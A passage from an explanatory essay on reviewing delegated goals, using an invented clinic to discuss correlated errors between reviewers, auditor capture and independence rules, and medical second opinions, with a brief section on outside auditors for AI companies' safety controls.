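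An adviser is the better choice when the answer depends on what the director knows or wants, such as whether faster urgent care is worth a longer wait for routine care. There is also little reason to replace the director when circumstances have changed, because she can acknowledge the change without embarrassment.

Requiring two approvals suits the letters and the longer form, because wrongly keeping them deprives 150 people a month of an appointment, and withdrawing them does the clinic little harm even if it's a mistake. It doesn't suit the booking system, because switching that off over a disagreement would also leave patients without appointments. The board could give the second person a veto over only the letters and the form, and leave the director to run the bookings.

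## How much a second reviewer adds when both make the same mistakes

A second person with a veto over the letters and the form protects the clinic's patients only by noticing something the director missed. Suppose the director would miss the flaw in 40 of 100 flawed goals, and a manager from another clinic would miss it in 20. If their misses are independent, the manager misses a fifth of the director's 40, so 8 flawed goals get past both. But the two learned the same job and may be reading the same dashboard. If the manager tends to miss the same flaws as the director, more than 8 get through, and in the worst case 20 do.

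### Correlated error as a number

A standard formula gives the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw:

chance that both miss = q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

The reviewers' miss rates, q₁ and q₂, are 0.4 and 0.2 in the example. Their product, 0.08, is the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw if they err independently. The rest of the formula is the effect of correlated error. In it, r is the correlation between the two reviewers' scores across all the flaws, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. This correlation is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

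Multiplying r by the square root converts it into a probability. The square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). For the director and the manager, the product is about 0.196. About 13 of the 100 flawed goals get past both reviewers when r is 0.25, and about 18 do when r is 0.5.

Doctors face the same problem when they test a patient twice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) applies an equivalent formula to a stool test that detects 90% of bowel cancers. Two tests would miss 1% of cancers if they were independent, 3.2% with a correlation of 0.25, 5.5% with 0.5 and 7.8% with 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the improvement from tenfold to less than twofold. The calculation assumes that one positive result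 is enough to act on, which for a delegation means that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the goal.

The reviewers' miss rates limit the values r can take. The chance that both miss a flaw can be no higher than the smaller of q₁ and q₂, and no lower than zero or q₁ + q₂ − 1, whichever is larger (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024, *Measuring Dependence between Events*). For the director and the manager, this keeps r between about −0.41 and 0.61. At 0.61, the director misses every flaw that the manager misses. Only reviewers with equal miss rates can reach an r of 1. Pohle and colleagues warn that r can therefore look modest even when two events overlap as much as possible, so an r of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of mistakes are shared.

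The second reviewer's skill matters even when the two reviewers' mistakes overlap as much as possible. The manager is a better reviewer than the director, so adding the manager still halves the number of flaws that get through, from 40 to 20. A reviewer only as good as the director would miss the same 40 flaws and add nothing.

### Two readers of 99,013 mammograms

Estimating r requires cases where somebody later learned the truth, and breast screening provides them. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each set of images without seeing each other's opinion, and the programme recalled the woman for more tests if either radiologist was suspicious. The researchers then collected results for about two years, until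 the next screening.

The first reader found 616 of the 866 cancers known by the end of the study and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those, so 168 got past both radiologists. Six of the 168 came to light because the radiographers who took the images had flagged them, and the other 162 were interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next.

Coolen and colleagues do not report a correlation, so the comparison with independent readers is a new calculation from their counts. It assumes that the second reader had the same miss rate as the first, 250/866, or about 29%.

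| | If the readers missed independently | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the second reader caught, out of the first reader's 250 misses | about 178 | 82 |
| Cancers that both readers missed | about 72 (8% of 866) | 168 (19% of 866) |

With equal miss rates, the formula simplifies to q² + rq(1 − q). Here, 0.194 = 0.083 + 0.205r, so r is about 0.54. The second reader still helped, but caught less than half of what an independent reader would be expected to catch.

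The estimate assumes that the readers were equally good, because the study does not give the second reader's own total. If second readers missed 25% of cancers, r would be about 0.62, and if they missed 35% it would be about 0.43. Norwegian data suggest that the middle of this range is about right. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) uses both readers' scores for 487,118 women. Both readers had flagged 2,327 of the cancers found at screening, and only one reader had flagged another 697. Neither had flagged 735 of the interval cancers. The same calculation gives an r of about 0.5, with or without 176 interval cancers that the programme had dismissed or cleared after a reader raised a suspicion.

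A bigger difficulty is that some interval cancers were not visible at screening. Both readers "miss" such a cancer, which raises r although neither has made a mistake. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the cancer could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. In other studies, about half were visible, mostly as faint signs. Counting only the visible cancers lowers r in the Dutch data to about 0.2 if the lower share is right and 0.4 if the higher one is. Even with the lower share, both readers missed about twice as many visible cancers as would be expected by chance.

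The 0.54 includes flaws that no reviewer could have seen, such as one that arises because a neighbouring clinic will close next month and nobody has announced it. More reviewers wouldn't catch these flaws, so the clinic's board should include them when estimating how many flawed goals will survive two reviews, but leave them out when estimating how often two reviewers miss something both could have seen.

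The second reader's suspicions led to 612 extra recalls, which found the 82 extra cancers but also included 530 women who did not have cancer. That is between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first reader found. Of the 612 women, 190 had a biopsy. The extra cancers were also somewhat less dangerous on average, since 59% of the invasive ones were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

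The second reader added only about 530 false alarms because the two readers' false alarms overlapped. If they had raised false alarms independently and at the same rate, the second would have added about 2,260. Fanshawe and colleagues make the general point that when two tests agree about healthy people, fewer healthy people get a positive result on at least one of them. So if the board looks for a reviewer who sees things very differently from the director, it should expect more reports of both real and imaginary flaws.

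The first reader's record may not show how a reader would perform alone. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently without the safety net of a second reader. Similarly, a director who knows that somebody else will check the target may check it less carefully herself. Part of what the second reviewer catches would then only make up for the director's reduced care.

### Asking the same person again

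The director could look again herself more easily than she could find another reviewer. The best evidence on whether this is an adequate substitute comes from numerical guesses. In a 2008 experiment, Vul and Pashler asked people for percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then surprised them with the same questions either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's first guess with an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging it with a stranger's. Averaging it with a second guess made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

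*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used far more data. In three successive years, a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 for the closest guess at the number of imitation pearls, diamonds or casino chips in a giant champagne glass. Visitors made almost 1.2 million guesses, and many guessed repeatedly. Averaging five guesses from one person was about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.4 to 1.7 people. Averaging ten was equivalent to 1.6 to 2.0 people, so ten guesses from one person were no better than one guess each from two people.

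Waiting between guesses helped. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. (This correlation is between numerical guesses, so it is not the r in the formula for missed flaws.) With a typical gap of more than six days, an unlimited supply of guesses from one person would match 1.9 to 2.5 people, which is almost the only case where one person could beat two. The players chose their own timing and were free to talk to each other, so some of the benefit may have come from learning. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, a registered replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment, Steegen et al. (2014), did not find that waiting helped, though accounts of its result differ.

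The casino researchers' explanation for this pattern applies to reviewers too. They divide the error in a guess into a part that everybody shares, a lasting personal lean, and random noise that changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also removes the personal leans. In their data, the leans varied about twice as much as the noise. If a person learns nothing between guesses, then averaging even an endless series of their guesses is only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about one and a half people.

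Neither method removes an error that everybody shares. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 chips, and the typical guess across more than 160,000 players was 86% too high. In the two earlier years the typical guess was 19% and 32% too low.

A director who reconsiders her target after three weeks may correct a judgement she made on a bad day, but she is less likely to correct a settled belief that shorter waits mean better care. A second reviewer may not hold that belief as firmly, but if all clinic managers hold it, adding more of them as reviewers will not help much.

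### Why separate people make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the programs' majority answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students in Virginia and California to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programs that passed 200 trial cases were then tested on a million more.

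Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 cases, and another failed on 936, including all of those 323. The r for this pair is only 0.59, the highest value possible given their different failure rates.

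The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

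Hard cases can make two reviewers' misses correlated even if the reviewers have nothing else in common and don't influence each other. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to see and half are hard. Each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all flaws. Both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all flaws. The correlation r is about 0.19.

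Another reason, Knight and Leveson suggest, is that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar probably happens to goals. The director drops the ideas she can see are bad before she shows a target to anyone. The remaining flaws are therefore the ones she finds hard to see, and a reviewer who resembles her will find them hard to see too.

A second or third opinion can still help when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It found 429 shared failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently, yet taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures by two thirds.

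They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to all the agents. This is an example of shared information, where two people who rely on the same document can go wrong together because of what it says or leaves out. The clinic has this problem if both reviewers see the average wait but not the referral count.

In a breast-screening trial in Oslo, giving one reader more information found more cancers than adding a second reader, and took about as long. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports results from four radiologists separately reading each of 24,301 examinations. One reader with two-dimensional images found 146 cancers. A second reader, who had the same images and detection software, raised the total to 175. One reader with both two- and three-dimensional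 images found 194. On normal cases, the two readers with only two-dimensional images typically spent 25 and 28 seconds, and the reader with both kinds spent 62.

The two readers with three-dimensional images found 55 cancers that both readers of flat images had missed. A panel later judged that 27 of these were clear enough on the flat images for a reader to have acted on them, so a more careful or differently trained reader might have caught them without new information. The other 28 were invisible on the flat images or left only a vague sign, so new information was essential.

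The effect of shared training is harder to separate from the difficulty of the problem, because a geometry problem is hard mainly for people who never learned to solve it. Knight and Leveson attributed the two mistakes about angles to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry. Sending the work to a different university would not have fixed this, since in their preliminary analysis they found every shared fault at both universities. A specialist in numerical analysis would have had a better chance of spotting the mistake involving cosines.

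Shared incentives can have the same effect as a shared blind spot. If the director and her deputy will both lose a bonus when the project stops, both may notice the missing referrals and say nothing. The mammogram and student-program results don't show how common this is, because neither the radiologists nor the students had an obvious reason to overlook an error. The European bank in Berg's study avoided the problem by not rewarding its risk managers for extra lending.

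### Choosing someone who differs in the right way

The board cannot measure r for its own reviewers, because it will never see enough flawed goals. Medical researchers also struggle when cases are rare. Fanshawe and colleagues had only ten patients with a recorded bowel cancer, and after they allowed for errors in the records, the plausible range for the correlation between two stool tests ran from 0.07 to 0.93. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that such software needs. The board can still ask what a possible reviewer has in common with the director. The answers in the table are guesses about the invented clinic.

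| Reviewer | Information | Training | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director, three weeks later | Same | Same | Same |
| Her deputy | Nearly the same | Similar | Similar, since both want the project to succeed |
| A manager from another clinic, working from her report | Same | Similar | Mostly different |
| The same manager, with referral counts from the family doctors | Different | Similar | Mostly different |
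| A family doctor who refers patients to the clinic | Different | Different | Different, but not neutral |

The manager from another clinic has no stake in the project. But if the manager's own clinic also aims for a lower average wait, the target will seem normal, and the director's report contains nothing that would make the manager question it. A reviewer from a different organisation shares few of the director's incentives but still has the same training and information. A colleague from the director's own organisation may share the incentives too.

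The easiest improvement is to give the manager the referral counts, which adds information without requiring a search for a different person. This works only if somebody has thought to collect them. A family doctor doesn't need the counts, having received the gloomy letter and filled in the longer form. But family doctors also want their own patients seen quickly and know little about the clinic's staffing or budget, so the board should expect some of their objections to be false alarms.

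## Who chooses, pays and replaces the reviewer: lessons from auditing

The clinic's board now has a promising candidate to review the target, a manager from another clinic with referral counts directly from the family doctors. The board must still decide who appoints the manager, who pays, and who can replace the manager. If the director does all three, a manager who had no stake in the project may gain one by accepting the job.

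Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. As a result, they have long experience of capture, which is when reviewers drift towards the side of the people they review.

### How a reviewer drifts

A company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one and drop a strict one. It doesn't have to ask for a favourable report, because auditors see that strict ones lose clients. Even in good faith, the clinic's director might telephone three managers, describe the target, and choose as reviewer the one who thinks it sounds sensible.

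Fees matter more when they make up a larger share of the reviewer's income. A manager who earns a full salary elsewhere and $2,000 for the review risks little by annoying the director, but a consultant with no other client risks losing their only one.

Other work for the same client can matter more to a reviewer than the fee for the review. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. A client that dismisses its auditor has to explain the decision to investors, but it can stop buying consulting without explaining why.

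Familiarity can sway a reviewer even when no money is at stake. People who have worked together for years come to trust each other's explanations, and loyalty between colleagues also affects doctors who give second opinions. A returning reviewer also has past conclusions to protect. If the manager approves the clinic's target at month three, objecting at month six means admitting to having missed something. The director has the same difficulty to a greater degree.

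A reviewer may also hope for work that nobody has offered yet. Auditors sometimes move to senior finance jobs at companies they have audited. The manager might hope that the director will put in a good word with the regional health board.

### Bias without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that auditors more often favour a client through unconscious bias than by knowingly hiding a flaw. They call the process moral seduction. An auditor with a reason to please the client gives more attention to evidence that supports the client and accepts a doubtful figure because it is defensible. Next year's figure is slightly more doubtful, but rejecting it would call the earlier one into question. The auditor can end up approving seriously misleading accounts through steps that each seemed reasonable.

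Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a simple test of this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. No real client stood to gain, so merely taking the company's side seems to have changed their judgement. Real auditors have more to gain from leniency, but they also face lawsuits and inspections, so the experiment can't show how large the bias is in practice.

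Some economists are less worried, because an auditor sells credibility and could lose many clients if one scandal destroyed it, as happened to Andersen after Enron. But fear of a scandal depends on somebody finding out, and it works best on auditors who know they are doing something wrong. The clinic's board would likewise learn little by asking the manager whether the director's friendship might affect the review, because the manager could be influenced without realizing it and honestly say no.

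### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses or pays its auditor. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured its emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

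The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors and close plants that broke the limits. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average (roughly $510 at the time), but a thorough audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often did not take the measurements at all, which is hard to explain by unconscious bias.

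The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new scheme and left the rest under the old one. In the new scheme, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee in the first year was 45,000 rupees (about $960), whatever the auditor reported.

Outside experts also repeated the measurements for a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but in the first year the researchers announced no penalty for doing badly. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

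Measurements of particulates, the dust and soot in a plant's exhaust, show how the old reports were inaccurate. The table gives the share of readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 73% | 19% |
| New scheme | 39% | 14% |

Under the old scheme, auditors placed nearly three quarters of plants in a narrow band where less than a fifth belonged, an excess of 54 percentage points. The back-check readings were generally much higher than the auditors'. The new scheme cut the excess to 25 points. Some of what remained may be harmless, since a plant reported in that band might really have been well below it.

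The published journal version of the study reports that auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' emissions were lower by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The average effect was modest, but the researchers had changed only who audited the plants and how.

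Honest reports could change what plants did only if the plants expected somebody to act on the reports. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers raised the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. In the preliminary results, inspectors cited plants for more violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection still had to be followed by several more steps before a plant was penalized.

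### Why nobody can say which reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. The auditors' pay also nearly doubled, and that alone would have let them afford to take the measurements. The accuracy bonus began a year later, when the auditors already had a year's experience of back-checks, so comparing the two years would not isolate the bonus's effect either.

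There is also a reason to expect the reforms to depend on one another. Suppose an auditor who honestly reports excess pollution loses the client, and with it two more years of fees at $510, or about $1,000. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

chance of a back-check × penalty for a false report > business lost by honesty

With back-checks on one visit in five, the penalty has to exceed about $5,000. If the plant cannot choose its auditor, the auditor loses no business by reporting honestly, so a small penalty is enough. But assigning auditors without any checks might achieve little, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could collect it and invent the readings.

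(This leaves out bribes, professional pride and the cost of taking the measurements. The figures are only meant to show why the parts belong together.)

The clinic's board could copy most of the package cheaply. It could list five suitable managers, pick one at random, and pay a fixed fee from its own budget. Someone else could telephone a few family doctors to check the referral counts in the manager's report. If the board kept the fixed fee but dropped the telephone calls, it might not get the results seen in Gujarat.

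### What the law asks of company auditors

After Enron collapsed, the United States tightened its auditing rules through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the regulations that followed. The European Union's main regulation, passed in 2014, covers audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. The table lists what these laws introduced. Legislators amend such rules, so current limits may differ from those shown.

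| Route to capture | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor | Shareholders usually appoint the auditor, after a recommendation from the board's audit committee |
| Fees | No fees that depend on the result | No fees that depend on the result, and extra safeguards if one client provides more than 15% of the auditor's income for three years |
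| Other business | No bookkeeping, valuations, design of financial systems, internal auditing or legal services, among others. The committee must approve other work | A similar list of banned services, and a cap on permitted ones at 70% of the average audit fee |
| Familiarity | The lead and reviewing partners leave after five years and stay away for five | The main partners leave after seven years and stay away for three. The firm leaves after ten years, or up to 20 if the company reopens the contract to bids |
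| Hopes of a job | A one-year wait before a member of the audit team takes a senior finance post at the client | A two-year wait for the main partners |

The most important difference between EU and US rules is that the EU makes companies change their audit firm periodically, while the US only makes the firm change the partner, the senior accountant in charge of the audit. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, consulted on requiring firm rotation in 2011 and later dropped the idea.

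Under both systems the company still pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced. Legislators instead kept the choice of auditor within the company but took it away from the managers who prepare the accounts. The clinic could do the same by having its board, rather than the director, appoint the reviewer. This helps only if the board is willing to hear bad news. If its members announced the target alongside the director in January, they too have a reason to prefer a friendly reviewer.

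### Whether a new auditor sees more

Advocates of rotation expect a new partner to find it easier to question last year's accounts, because that partner did not approve them. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found some support for this. After a change of partner, companies discovered and announced more errors in accounts they had already published, but the new partners did not appear to prevent more errors in the accounts they audited themselves.

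Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential PCAOB data on more than 3,300 clients of six large US audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little improvement after a change. The exception was that companies announced more corrections in the first two years after a change, as Laurion and colleagues had found.

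Gipper and colleagues calculated that they would have detected quite small effects on one of their main measures, so noisy data are unlikely to explain the average of zero there. They suggest instead that five years may be too short for capture to do much damage where inspections are strict and lawsuits are common. If so, their result supports the five-year limit at least as much as it undermines it. It cannot show how partners would behave after 15 years, because none stayed that long.

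Other studies had different results. Kuang and colleagues, who also studied US companies, found some evidence of more misstatements after a partner had to leave, and Dutch data suggest more errors in an auditor's first year. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), by Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, reported a more favourable result in China, where auditors corrected clients' draft accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first. The loan officers in Argentina also improved before a handover, giving more honest ratings when they expected a successor.

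Changing the whole firm is more disruptive. Among the 431 firm changes in their data, Gipper and colleagues found that new auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, which suggests that a fresh look helped. Government inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new auditors' work, which suggests that context was lost. However, companies often change auditors because something has gone wrong, and that could produce both results even if rotation had no effect.

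Gujarat's old scheme made audit firms leave a client after three years, yet their reports were still mostly worthless. This suggests that rotating firms is not enough when the client chooses the replacement, because each new firm has the same reason to be lenient as the last.

### When to replace a reviewer

We would expect small average effects if rotation reduces capture about as much as it increases loss of context. As an invented example, suppose that a reviewer who knew everything about a foundation's research programme and felt no loyalty to it would miss 20 of every 100 flaws. Unfamiliarity adds 16 misses in the first annual review, and this number halves every year. Capture adds no misses in the first year and 3 more each year after that.

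| Year | Misses from unfamiliarity | Misses from capture | Total misses | Average per year so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 31 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 32.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 31 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 33 | 32.2 |

The reviewer misses the fewest flaws in year three. The foundation should still keep them for year four, because a newcomer would miss 36 flaws. The long-run average number of missed flaws is lowest if the foundation replaces each reviewer after four years, but replacing them after three or five raises it by less than half a flaw.

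Misses rise from 33 in the fifth year to 36 in a replacement's first year because the change removes 12 misses due to capture and adds 15 due to unfamiliarity. A researcher who compared only the totals might conclude that rotation does slight harm. If the foundation could familiarize the new reviewer with the work beforehand, most of the misses that rotation adds would disappear.

Audit firms try to do this. Gipper and colleagues found signs that, at large clients, the next partner works alongside the current one before taking over. But the newcomer may learn to see the client as the outgoing partner does. The foundation could reduce this risk by giving a new reviewer the records and letting them question staff before they hear the old reviewer's opinion.

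The clinic's project has only three reviews, so if the board appointed a new reviewer for each, every review would be done by someone unfamiliar with the project. The board would do better to appoint one manager for all three and agree that neither the director nor the board can end the appointment early because of an unwelcome report.

### Auditors for six AI companies

AI developers are about to make similar appointments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that a voluntary agreement signed at the White House in September calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether companies' safety controls work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will hire its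 own auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the agreement does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, though her own firm sells such assessments.

One outside assessment at OpenAI shows that a reviewer who refuses payment can still depend on the company under review. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit Transluce says it will take no fee from the company. But OpenAI must approve the assessors, decides whether to grant further access they request, and can ask for redactions of confidential material. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

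### Reviewing a goal without a standard

The agreement covers whether the companies' controls work, but not whether a company should be building a particular model at all. The auditors in Gujarat had a similarly narrow question to answer. The law set a maximum for particulates, and a second team could visit the same chimney within days to check whether the auditor had reported truthfully. Someone reviewing a goal often has no such limit to check against. If the manager concludes that shorter waits are not worth the lost referrals and the director disagrees, they can't settle the disagreement by taking a measurement.

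The board therefore cannot pay an accuracy bonus for most of the review. Paying for objections would encourage false alarms, and paying for smooth progress would discourage the reviewer from objecting at all. Reputation is also a weaker incentive than in auditing. An auditor who approves false accounts may be disgraced when the company fails, but a reviewer who approves a poor goal can usually say that reasonable people disagreed.

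Unconscious bias also has more influence when the right answer is ambiguous. Moore and colleagues' argument depends on auditors having several defensible answers, and someone judging a goal has more defensible answers than someone checking an invoice. So the arrangements that make it easier for reviewers to be honest, such as who appoints them and whether their fee is safe, probably matter more for goals than for accounts. No experiment has tested this directly, and the Gujarat results cannot show how much of the benefit would remain without the back-checks.

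Part of a goal review can still have a standard, such as the purpose the director wrote down in January. The board can also ask the manager to separate the facts from the judgement. Somebody else can check the number of referrals before and after the letters, but whether losing half the routine referrals is acceptable is a judgement, and for that the board must rely on having chosen the reviewer well.

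Random assignment also needs adjusting, because a manager drawn at random might know nothing about the clinic's kind of patients, whereas any competent team can measure soot. Drawing at random from a short list of people who understand the work keeps some of the protection that random assignment gives. If the principal is the most senior person in the organisation and has no board, a professional association or another outside body could draw the name.

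Finally, a goal reviewer who is paid after each review can lose income by recommending that a project end. A company's auditor mostly avoids this conflict of interest because the company still needs an audit after a bad report. If the clinic pays the manager $2,000 after each of the three reviews, the manager stands to lose $4,000 by advising the board to end the project at month three. The board should promise the full $6,000 at the start and pay it even if the project ends after the first review.

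## What the reviewer should see: lessons from second opinions in medicine

The clinic's board has chosen a manager from another clinic as the reviewer and must now decide what to send them. It could forward the director's progress report, along with her view that the work should continue, or it could send only the referral counts, the waiting times and copies of the letters. The report would save the manager time and provide context missing from the figures, but it would also reveal which answer the director hopes for. Doctors who give second opinions must similarly choose whether to read the first doctor's conclusion.

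### How often a second opinion changes something

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), by James Naessens and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, compared the referral diagnoses of 286 patients sent there by primary care practices with their final diagnoses. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, was more precise in 66%, and was distinctly different in 21%. In its press release, Mayo Clinic combined the last two groups and announced that as many as 88% of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. But most of these were refinements, and a family doctor who writes "joint pain" and asks a specialist to find the cause hasn't made a mistake.

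*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications and found changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis after second opinions in up to 69% of cases. One earlier review it cites gives a range of 12% to 69%, so the highest figure is a poor guide to the typical rate.

Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, studied a much larger group, the 6,791 patients in a US programme that offers employees free second opinions. According to Jahanzeb, the second doctor changed the diagnosis for 14.8% of them and the treatment for 37.4%. Among the 588 cancer and blood-disease patients, the figures were 5.1% and 27.0%.

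Doctors can agree about what is wrong with a patient and still weigh the benefits and side effects of a treatment differently. A board should likewise expect some disagreement over goals even when everyone has the facts right.

### Why a changed opinion may not be a better one

These rates come from patients who had a reason to seek a second opinion. *Choice of oncologist and influencing factors* analysed a survey of 110 people in a pancreatic cancer registry. Those who trusted their first oncologist and felt comfortable with them had about 92% lower odds of seeing another, although the sample was small and the true reduction could be anywhere from 58% to 99%. In *Seeking a second medical opinion*, a national survey in Israel, 38% of people who had sought a second opinion gave doubts about the diagnosis or treatment as a reason. Similarly, a board that calls in a reviewer only when somebody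 is worried will hear more objections per review than one that has every project reviewed.

The second doctor may also have new information. In *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment*, Heeg, Civil and colleagues (2019) compared first and second opinions for 470 patients who had not yet started treatment. The opinions differed for 45% of patients, and for 29% the difference was major, such as drug treatment before surgery instead of surgery first. They differed more often when the second hospital had taken new images (51%, against 37% without them) or a new biopsy (54% against 40%). Doctors may order more tests when a case already looks doubtful, so the tests don't necessarily explain the whole gap. Still, new scans probably led to some of the changes that might otherwise be credited to the second doctor's judgment.

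Even with identical information, a disagreement does not show who was right. Suppose each patient has two possible treatments, only one of which is right, and two doctors each independently pick the right one 80% of the time. They will disagree about 32 of every 100 patients. The first doctor will be right about 16 of them and the second doctor about the other 16, so patients who always follow the second opinion will gain nothing. A researcher who counted changes would still report that second opinions had changed the treatment of 32% of patients.

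A more accurate reviewer changes fewer decisions but does more good. If the second doctor is right 90% of the time, the two doctors will disagree about only 26 patients. The second doctor will be right about 18 of them and wrong about 8, a net gain of 10.

To tell whether a second opinion is better, researchers need something to compare both opinions with. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR*, a Chinese study of laboratory tests on breast tumours, single readers agreed with reference scores 81% of the time, compared with 91% for readings that included a second opinion. *Diagnostic discordance between referral impressions, clinical assessment, and final electrodiagnostic findings* compared opinions with the diagnosis made after electrical tests of patients' nerves and muscles. The referring diagnosis matched in 35% of 101 patients,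 and the consultant's diagnosis before the test matched in 71%. A match required the same first-listed diagnosis code, which is a harsh standard for a short referral note, but the gap is large.

A second opinion can change a patient's care much more often than it finds a problem the first one missed. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study of 209 patients in which a second look at breast ultrasound altered care for 33% but found an additional cancer in only 5%. Some of the other changes may also have helped, for example by sparing a patient a biopsy.

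### What happened to the patients afterwards

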